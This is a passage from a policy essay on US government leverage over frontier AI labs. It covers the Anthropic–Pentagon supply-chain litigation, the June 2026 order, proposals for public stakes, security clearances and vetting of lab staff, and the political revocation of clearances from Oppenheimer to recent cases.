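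On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the company didn't meet section 3252's definition of a risk, but she rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. By the time she ruled, the government had largely given up the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. The evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once it was on the department's systems.

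The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 act requires no bad motive and that its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Claude might have no kill switch, but wrote that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military can't keep using models "trapped in amber". On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

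Bot Mutiny also recounts Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. She thought the act was aimed at subversion and deceit and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The Pentagon had a real problem, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know that the supplier won't make the next version refuse in the middle of a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the department could have dealt with it by buying from another supplier, as Anthropic's lawyer pointed out at the May hearing (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the broader terms by then. A fear of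 sabotage is also hard to credit because the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

The two rulings overlap less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Together, the rulings leave the Pentagon free to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors stop dealing with the company altogether. The courts do disagree about whether the government was punishing speech.

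On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was also open in October (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

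If the panel's decision stands, exclusion may be a more useful threat for the government than the Defense Production Act. Officials don't have to show that they can compel a company to supply anything, and they don't have to compensate it for its losses. Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and a smaller lab might go out of business before it could win its case.

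### From informal requests to the June order

The White House also influenced who could use Anthropic's models, without invoking any statute. In the spring of 2026, it asked the company not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer, which cited the Wall Street Journal, officials apparently feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

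Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but the same government had blacklisted it about two months earlier, so I wouldn't put much weight on the word "voluntary".

Trump's executive order of 2 June gave such cooperation a more regular form by providing for voluntary sharing of covered frontier models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes a 30-day government review that companies are asked but not required to accept, and adds that Trump had backed away from signing a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier.

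This kind of early access helps with one insider problem, because people outside the company learn that a powerful model exists and what it can do. But it gives them no power over a chief executive who misuses the model, and a company can decline to take part. A pre-release review also misses undisclosed internal models.

### The proposals for government shares

Three days after signing the order, Trump said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already been privately suggesting a government stake to officials, and in April he had outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of AI's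 economic gains.

Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a much larger plan on 2 June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, giving ordinary Americans dividends, voting rights and representation on company boards. The label "tax" matters legally because the government doesn't owe compensation for a tax, as it does for a taking of property. Shareholders would almost certainly argue in court that this tax was actually a taking.

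David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected that nationalisation would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". His worry applies more to a stake that lets officials choose directors than to a small one without votes. Lichtenberg also objects that taxpayers would be buying into companies that lose billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

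How well a government shareholding protects against insiders depends on the rights attached to the shares. Dividends would not stop a thief or a saboteur. Directors appointed by the fund could demand information from a chief executive or vote to dismiss one, which would be a real check if they understood the work. But if the president chose the fund's directors, he would gain influence over the company's leadership, and a great deal of it under the Sanders plan.

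### New insiders or more observers

Voluntary testing, embedded officials and a small shareholding mostly add observers, who can still do harm. An inspector might, for example, sell training methods to a foreign government. But as long as the model stays on the company's servers and officials have no permission to change it, they can't retrain it or steal the weights.

A contract can add insiders even if no one calls it a transfer of control. Once Anthropic had supplied Claude Gov, for example, whoever administered it on the government side had more practical power over that copy than Amodei did. They could run it for purposes he had prohibited, and he would have had no direct way of knowing. A compulsory order to deliver the weights would have the same effect, but an order that only required the company to serve the government first, from its own data centres, would not change who has access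 to the weights.

State-run projects and full government ownership change who gives the orders, but they may not change the workforce much. When Truman seized the steel mills, the companies' presidents stayed on to run them for the government. AI engineers would be even harder to replace than steel executives.

If the government takes a copy of a model, the lab's engineers can still steal or sabotage the original, and officials and contractors now have a copy too. To replace the lab's insiders rather than add to them, the government would have to take away the company's copy and its staff's access. Neither the June order nor a shareholding would do that.

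## Security clearances for lab staff and what vetting can detect

Vetting is probably the easiest part of a state security regime to extend to the labs, because the companies would keep their weights, computers and managers. The June memorandum on national security, NSPM-11, already offers some help with vetting. The value of vetting depends on what investigators can learn about a person and how often they are wrong.

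### One researcher's path to a clearance

Suppose an American lab wins a classified contract and wants a researcher named Ruth to work on it. She is 31, was born in Ohio, has student loans and is married to a Canadian. Ruth can't apply for a clearance herself. The lab has to sponsor her for work that requires one, and it must hold a facility clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months to get. The lab's most senior manager also needs a personal clearance at the same level as the facility clearance.

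Sponsorship rules limit how much clearances can do for AI security, because people are sponsored only if they need access to classified information, and a private lab's weights are usually unclassified. Under the current rules, an employee who can copy the lab's best model but does not work on a classified contract does not need a clearance.

RAND lists the federal steps, from a conditional job offer to enrolment in continuous vetting. Ruth first fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and parts of her medical history. Lying on it is a crime. Investigators then check records and interview Ruth and people who know her. They will probably come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025),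 a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

An official called an adjudicator then judges the file against 13 federal guidelines, known as SEAD-4. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. The adjudicator considers the whole person, so Ruth's loans shouldn't matter if she is paying them, and in-laws in Canada are much less of a problem than in-laws in Russia. Hiding a gambling debt could hurt her more than the debt itself. If any doubt remains, the guidelines require the adjudicator to decide against her.

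The latest average times for contractors, as ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports them, are:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

If someone hired by a frontier lab waits eight months for a clearance, the model they were hired to work on may be obsolete by the time they can start. Recent figures for clearance times are hard to compare with older ones, because DCSA used to report only the fastest 90% of cases. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed from 2024 was inaccurate, and that much of the data Congress and the public had seen since 2020 made the process look faster than it was.

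About 80% of workers going through federal vetting start work on a preliminary decision before the process finishes, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. The council, which runs the government's vetting reforms, says such a decision "accepts manageable risk based on partial data". A lab that copied this practice would get its researchers sooner, but some would start before their vetting was complete.

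If the work belongs to a compartment, a cleared employee also needs approval from the compartment's managers and must sign another secrecy agreement. A lab could set up similar compartments without government help, and would probably gain more from them than from background checks, because compartments limit what a spy can take even when vetting has failed to identify the spy.

Clearances are also common. About 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal 2026, and 2.2 to 2.4 million had access, according to ClearanceJobs. The figures come from the Pentagon and exclude four of its intelligence agencies, but include some people who have left their jobs.

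### Continuous vetting in operation

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people like Ruth every few years. DCSA stopped offering almost all of these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Continuous vetting has replaced them, with record checks that produce an alert when they find a possible problem. Contractors also update their questionnaire every five years.

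DCSA's director told reporters that the government had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in its vetting system by December 2024 (Defense One, 2025). About 984,000 of those now enrolled work in industry. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people each quarter. A lab with 1,000 cleared staff could therefore expect around 45 alerts a year if its staff triggered them at the same rate.

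A person has to look into each alert. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), testimony for GAO, reports that the number needing review grew from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 by the spring of 2025. The volume has fallen since late 2025, but the backlog of alerts requiring further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Contractors complained to DCSA that they don't know how long cases take to resolve, and that some of the people under review still work in trusted positions. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor".

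The checks also miss a lot. Harris and Harris report that the clearance process doesn't use data from the dark web, advertising identifiers or native-language checks of foreign sources, and an expert told them that a criminal record in one county may go unnoticed after someone moves. More data would help, but continuous vetting can only find things that leave a record. If Ruth took a bribe in cash and photographed her screen, her credit history might not show it. The lab would have a better chance of catching her through its own access logs.

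Vetting also creates a security problem, because the files record who has debts, secrets or relatives abroad. Stolen files on a few thousand AI researchers would give a foreign intelligence service a good list of people to approach. In 2015, two breaches at the federal personnel office compromised vetting files on over 22 million people. The Pentagon began building a replacement computer system in 2016, and Czyz told Congress that it still wasn't finished ten years later.

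### Staff who are not American citizens

ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains that Executive Order 12968 restricts eligibility for a clearance to American citizens. Even the best engineer at a lab is ineligible without citizenship. The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information when a project urgently needs a rare skill and no suitable citizen is available.

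The authorization never goes above Secret. It covers one programme or project and ends when the work does, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. Under the Pentagon checklist that STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces, the person can't represent a foreign government or start on interim access while waiting for a decision. These terms suit a specialist brought in for a single task but fit badly with a frontier lab, where researchers move between projects and much of the most sensitive work might count as Top Secret if officials classified it.

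No one has published figures for how many frontier researchers a citizens-only clearance rule would exclude. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel, cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure overstates how many would be excluded, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. If only half of that group lacked citizenship, the rule would still exclude about a third of the country's leading researchers.

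Harris and Harris suggest "aggressively expanding" Limited Access Authorizations. Issuing more of them would not be enough, because each one covers a single project and allows access to nothing above Secret. The government would also have to change those terms.

Foreign lab staff can lose access to models quickly under export controls. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models.

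Export controls and security clearances have different citizenship rules. A green card holder isn't a "foreign person" under export law but can't hold a clearance. A lab that replaced its export checks with clearances would therefore shut out people whom the Commerce Department's rules allow in.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Spies are rare, so most people flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be innocent. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, gives the standard example of a hypothetical agency that polygraphs all 10,000 of its employees, 10 of whom are spies. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result must look before someone fails.

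| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Stricter threshold, set to spare innocent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

At the first threshold, the test wrongly fails 16% of the 9,990 innocent people. The agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, so anyone who fails is still almost certainly innocent. Under the stricter threshold, it has to investigate only 41 people, but eight of the ten spies pass, and the agency may now trust them more than before. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

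A second test is of limited help. If the agency retested all 1,606 with an equally accurate and fully independent test, about 256 innocent people would fail again, along with six of the eight spies. In practice the tests would not be independent, because someone who fails one test because of nerves may well fail the next.

A background investigation may be considerably better than a polygraph at finding some problems, but its error rates are largely unknown. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2018, partly because the government lacked measures of the quality of its investigations. A lab therefore can't use the numbers in the example to estimate how many innocent researchers a clearance system would reject. They do show that, in a lab with 1,000 people and perhaps one spy, a good result proves very little and the lab should treat a bad result as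 a reason to look further.

### Debt, foreign ties and ambition

Vetting looks mainly for traits that make a person easier to turn. Debt makes a person easier to bribe. Relatives or property in a hostile country give its government something to threaten. Concealment suggests that a person may lie again, and a hidden affair or addiction can be used for blackmail. Investigators can check for all of these using bank records, travel records and what other people tell them.

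The 13 guidelines for granting security clearances don't include ambition for power. Ambition isn't misconduct and leaves no reliable record, and rejecting ambitious people would make it hard for a lab to find a chief executive. An adjudicator would have had no guideline to apply even to the lab chief whom sources for Harris and Harris called power-hungry. The guidelines would cover someone who supported overthrowing the government by force or had a record of deceiving colleagues, but not an executive who has broken no rule yet and might use a decisive AI system to take power when the chance came.

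There is also a good reason to leave ambition out of the vetting criteria. An official who could reject people for wanting too much power could use that authority to remove rivals, and officials have already revoked clearances as political punishment.

Loyalty to a superior is even harder to treat as a warning sign, because employers value it and referees offer it as praise. Yet a chief executive who wanted to build a secret bias into a model would look for a loyal engineer to do it. Even if a perfectly vetted workforce with no debts, no foreign ties and great devotion to its leader were well protected against Chinese intelligence, it would have little protection against that leader.

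### Vetting without government custody

Several proposals would give labs more access to government vetting while leaving the models under company control. They differ mainly in who investigates staff and how many people are vetted.

Harris and Harris want a faster clearance process for a national AI project. Private firms could do some of the checking, and an executive order would tie access to the results and let labs hire and fire based on them, to prevent wrongful termination suits. An executive order probably couldn't override state employment law without a statute, so the hiring and firing provision would likely need Congress. The process doesn't depend on the government owning or holding anything, though Harris and Harris designed it for a project with heavy state involvement.

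A plan from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, aims at Security Level 5, a standard meant to withstand the most capable states. Two federal agencies would develop screening for staff with sensitive access, and employment law would change where necessary. The plan cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The comparison is helpful because private companies run most American nuclear power reactors and must investigate and psychologically assess anyone who gets unescorted access, even if that person sees no classified information. The plan would also limit how fast anyone, including an insider, can move data out. It only partly avoids government custody, since it calls for secure data centres that the government would own.

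Khawam and Schnabel would scale the checks to the harm a person could do. Most foreign employees would face only a check of their status and of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on biological or cyber weapons would face questions about travel, contacts and business in certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would get something close to a clearance investigation, with continuous vetting. The lab would also log people's prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs.

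This is the most practical of the proposals because it puts the heaviest burden on the smallest group. But it grew out of export rules and concentrates on foreign employees. An American with the same access to the weights could sell them just as easily, so the strictest tier should apply regardless of nationality.

California law, which covers most frontier labs, is an obstacle to confidential vetting. If a company hires an outside investigator, the employee must be told the nature of the inquiry and can request a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that such findings shouldn't go to the candidate. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation. A researcher could then lose her career for reasons that neither she nor the lab can examine. That could leave her worse off than a cleared contractor,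 who normally gets written reasons and a chance to contest them.

The field-wide agenda by Gekker and colleagues leaves open whether the government should give AI researchers security clearances or run only selected parts of the clearance investigation, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence. Experts ranked enhanced vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness. Running selected checks looks better for labs with many foreign staff, because it avoids the citizenship requirement for clearances.

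Labs can also do a good deal themselves. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out five levels of staff vetting and monitoring, which it describes as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. The top level includes interviews with the employee and referees, and requires two people to be present in the most sensitive areas so that security there doesn't depend entirely on having judged either of them correctly. The standard notes that companies may still need government help against the most capable states. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) states that "even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate this risk" and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch.

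### Discrimination, recruitment and China's travel controls

In January 2026, eleven senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). They argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and that Beijing can threaten people abroad, so vetting that finds a clean record offers little reassurance.

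The senators are right that coercion can begin after someone has passed every check. But a ban is also a test, and a crude one. In the earlier example of an agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, suppose that 3,000 of the staff are Chinese citizens, including eight of the spies. These numbers are invented and chosen to favour a ban. Dismissing all 3,000 would remove eight spies and 2,992 innocent people, nearly twice as many innocent people as the polygraph flagged to catch the same number of spies. Two spies would remain, and Beijing could still put pressure on American citizens with family in China.

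Individual checks can also discriminate if investigators treat ordinary family ties as suspicious. Navy Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports that academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges. Their immediate worry is automated vetting of university researchers. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, said such tools should support human analysts, who can assess context and intent. At a lab, a rule based on specific contacts and conduct would be fairer than one based on nationality, but only if employees could see and answer the investigators' findings.

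Vetting makes recruitment harder even among people with nothing to hide. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs to avoid it. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance systems can't bring in outside AI experts quickly enough for a national security crisis. The administration seems to want foreign researchers to stay. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, describes an August strategy that promises to attract and retain "top-tier global talent", a change from the previous year's claim that such talent undercuts American workers.

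China has reportedly gone further and restricted some AI staff's travel. The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had to hand their passports to its parent company. Shortly before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that officials were telling prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, China barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta was buying, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale. These controls make it harder for foreign companies to hire people who know a lab's methods, but they don't stop anyone from sending a file abroad. American clearance holders generally have to report foreign travel, but most can still go. If a lab tried to keep its foreign researchers' passports, many of those researchers would probably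 leave before the rule took effect.

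## Taking away clearances to punish dissent

A clearance belongs to the government even when its holder works for a private company. Officials can withdraw it because they doubt that the holder will be reliable, without proving that the person has done anything wrong. If the job requires a clearance, the employer then has to reassign or dismiss them, and other employers with the same requirement can't hire them either. A prosecutor would need an offence, evidence and a jury to do as much damage through the courts.

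The standard is low for a good reason. An agency that learns an engineer has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer can't leave the engineer in place until a trial is over. But the same standard lets officials remove a critic, and those officials work for a president whom the critic may have annoyed.

### The Oppenheimer case

J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the Los Alamos laboratory during the Manhattan Project. In 1953 he was still a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons work. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. On 21 December Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, told Oppenheimer that the commission was suspending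 his clearance and that he could resign instead of contesting the suspension. Oppenheimer refused, because resigning would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve.

The letter of charges against Oppenheimer had 24 items. Nearly all concerned Communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from the 1930s and early 1940s, and what he had told security officers about them. The most damaging was that he had lied to Army security officers about a conversation in the winter of 1942–43, in which a friend told him of a possible channel for passing research to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer had turned the idea down, but he waited months to report it.

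The last charge was about policy. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead with the bomb in January 1950, and the letter accused Oppenheimer of continuing to oppose it and discouraging other scientists from working on it.

A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Its members had first spent a week reading FBI files that the commission kept from the defence. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances, so they had to leave the room when the discussion turned to secrets. The FBI was also tapping his phone and sent Strauss reports of his conversations with his lawyers.

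All three board members found Oppenheimer loyal, but two voted against restoring his clearance, partly because they considered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing". The third, the chemist Ward Evans, pointed out that the commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, when it already knew almost everything now held against him.

The commission announced its own decision on 29 June. Physics Today's *Decision* (1954) records that Strauss, Thomas Murray, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell voted to deny Oppenheimer access, and only Henry Smyth voted to reinstate him. Oppenheimer's consulting contract ran out the next day, and his clearance would have lapsed with it. The decision therefore kept the country's secrets from him for only about one extra day, and its real effect was to brand him publicly as a security risk.

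The commission found "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character. It did not accuse him of leaking or mishandling anything, as the Washington Examiner's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says* notes. Murray, in a separate opinion, called him disloyal. The majority wrote that it had attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate.

Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer in December 2022. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said the process was flawed and had broken the commission's own regulations. She concluded in her order that the commission's political leaders had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy". She also cited a commission lawyer who had reviewed the case years later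 and found that "the system failed".

The majority had expressly denied the motive that Granholm identified. Anyone who read only the 1954 opinion would have seen a ruling about dishonesty and bad associations, supported by a lie that Oppenheimer really had told. Most people who have led eventful lives have something in their files that could be used the same way. Oppenheimer kept his job in Princeton, which required no clearance, but he had been dead for 55 years when the government admitted what had happened.

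### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen was a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he worked on secret American projects, and in 1945 the military sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers. In June 1950 the Army revoked his clearance after the FBI alleged that he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, and the government never showed that he had spied.

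Qian decided to go back to China because he could no longer do his work. American officials treated him as too dangerous to employ, but they also kept him from leaving because he knew too much. They seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and confined him to the Los Angeles area for most of the next five years. In 1955 they let him leave during talks in which China released captured American airmen. He went on to lead the Chinese missile programme. Dan Kimball, who was under secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance, later called the affair the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

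China would probably have built missiles without Qian, though more slowly, because it also had Soviet missile designs and other engineers trained abroad. But the United States turned a scientist who had recently applied for citizenship into the head of a rival's weapons programme, on evidence it never tested in court. American AI labs run the same risk because so many of their leading researchers come from abroad.

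### What the law allows

The Supreme Court came close to limiting revocations in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was an engineer and senior executive at a manufacturer that worked for the armed forces. The Navy had his access withdrawn in 1953 over alleged Communist associations, including those of his former wife. The company had no other work for him. His income fell from $18,000 a year to $4,400 as a draftsman, and he never learned who had accused him.

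Eight of the nine justices sided with Greene. They held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a system that took away a person's livelihood without letting him confront his accusers, but they left open whether such a system would be constitutional. Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that gives contractors' employees written reasons and, usually, a hearing at which they can question witnesses. The order lets an agency head skip these steps when he or she decides that national security requires it, and a later president can rewrite the order.

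*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) matters more today. Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a nuclear submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance because of old criminal convictions and a drinking problem. He appealed to a board that hears federal employees' cases, but the Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board couldn't review the Navy's refusal. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the agency responsible for protecting the information should judge how a person is likely to behave.

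*Egan* leaves room for some legal challenges. The Court wrote that judges hold back in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which implies that Congress could authorize review. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided a few months later, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though it would not review the agency's ordinary reasons. Courts have also long made agencies follow their own rules. In July 2026 a divided appeals court required the CIA and the director of national intelligence's office to let officers fired over diversity assignments appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. That case concerned dismissals, though, and the government has asked the full court to rehear it.

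Congress has passed one direct protection. Since 2014 a federal statute has prohibited agency personnel from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a report of wrongdoing that the holder made through an approved channel, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. It has serious gaps:

- It doesn't protect someone who criticises the government in a newspaper, even without revealing any secrets.
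- It tells reviewers to give the "utmost deference" to an agency's assessment of the threat to national security.
- It gives the employee no right to go to court over the merits. A panel of inspectors general can look at the case, but it can only recommend that the agency put things right.
- It is addressed to agency personnel, so it is at best unclear whether it restrains an order from the president.

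Marcus Allen's case shows how slowly the internal remedies can work. Allen was an FBI employee who was neither famous nor powerful. He lost access in early 2022, under President Biden, after he sent colleagues material that questioned the official account of the attack on the Capitol. He went about 27 months without pay before the bureau restored his clearance in 2024 and paid him for the lost time.

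### From John Brennan to whole companies

In August 2018 the White House announced that President Trump was revoking the clearance of John Brennan, a former director of the CIA who had become one of his loudest critics. The official statement cited Brennan's "erratic conduct", but Trump then told the Wall Street Journal that he linked the decision to the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Brennan lost little in practice, because he had left government and could still criticise the president on television. The New York Times reported the following year that officials had never completed the paperwork.

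In his second term, Trump used the power far more widely. The table draws partly on the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026) and the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026).

| Date | Whose clearances | Background |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 50 former officials | Most had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia was behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop |
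| March 2025 | 15 named people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Liz Cheney and the lawyer Mark Zaid, plus the rest of Biden's family | Mostly political opponents and people who had investigated or sued Trump |
| March and April 2025 | Lawyers at Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey | Trump objected to the firms' clients, causes or former staff |
| April 2025 | Chris Krebs and colleagues at SentinelOne | Krebs had said that the 2020 election was secure |
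| August 2025 | 37 current and former national security officials | Some had worked on the assessment of Russian interference in 2016 |
| August 2026 | Frank Kendall, Biden's Air Force secretary | Officials claimed he had disclosed sensitive information about the jet that Qatar gave Trump |

Kendall denies disclosing anything classified. If the officials are right that he did, that is an ordinary reason to revoke a clearance, but outsiders have no good way of telling whether they are right. Kendall announced that he would sue together with others who had lost clearances since January 2025 (Stassis, 2026, *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*).

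Krebs's case is the closest to what a lab employee might face, because he worked for a private technology company. He had led the federal agency for cybersecurity until Trump dismissed him in November 2020 for contradicting claims that the election was rigged. By April 2025 he was a senior executive at SentinelOne, which sells security software. Trump's memorandum revoked his clearance and ordered an investigation of his time in government. It also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, naming SentinelOne, pending a review by agencies. It accused none of his colleagues of wrongdoing. A second memorandum, signed the same day, treated the University of Pennsylvania the same way because of its ties to Miles Taylor, a former official who had written anonymously against Trump.

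SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum, saying that this was his fight and not the company's. Reuters asked 33 large American cybersecurity companies and three industry groups to comment on what had happened to SentinelOne, and only one of the groups did. The companies knew Krebs well, and many had government customers. Fear would explain their silence, though the silence doesn't prove they were afraid.

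The August 2025 list also included Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist who worked on AI at the National Security Agency. Unlike Brennan, Nguyen still needed his clearance to do his job, so the government lost an AI specialist. The New York Times reported that the agency's acting director had tried to save him.

### The law firms and Mark Zaid in court

The orders against the law firms suspended clearances, but they also sought to keep the firms' lawyers out of federal buildings and to make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Trump withdrew the order against one firm, Paul Weiss, a week after issuing it, when the firm agreed to provide tens of millions of dollars' worth of free legal work for causes he approved of. Paul Clement, the lawyer for the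 other firms, later told an appeals court that Paul Weiss's lawyers had done nothing in that week to become more trustworthy with secrets.

Four firms sued, and all four won in the trial court. In the first ruling, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell found that no president had ever issued orders like these against a law firm. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates wrote that the government "makes no bones about why it chose its target". In the fourth ruling, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (June 2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that every court to have considered such an order had permanently blocked it in full.

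Zaid's case is only about clearances. He has represented whistleblowers for more than 30 years, including the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and he can't do much of that work without access to classified information. Trump has called him a "sleazeball" and suggested that someone sue him for treason. On 23 December 2025, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to stop enforcing the March memorandum against him (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

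Ali accepted that under *Egan* courts can't second-guess an agency's judgement that a person is a risk, but no agency had made such a judgement about Zaid. Law&Crime quotes him as writing that Zaid's claims "challenge the legality of denying him any such individualized review". On that basis, he found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for his legal work, and had damaged his career and reputation without any hearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* adds as a further ground that the revocation interfered with the right of Zaid's clients to choose their lawyer.

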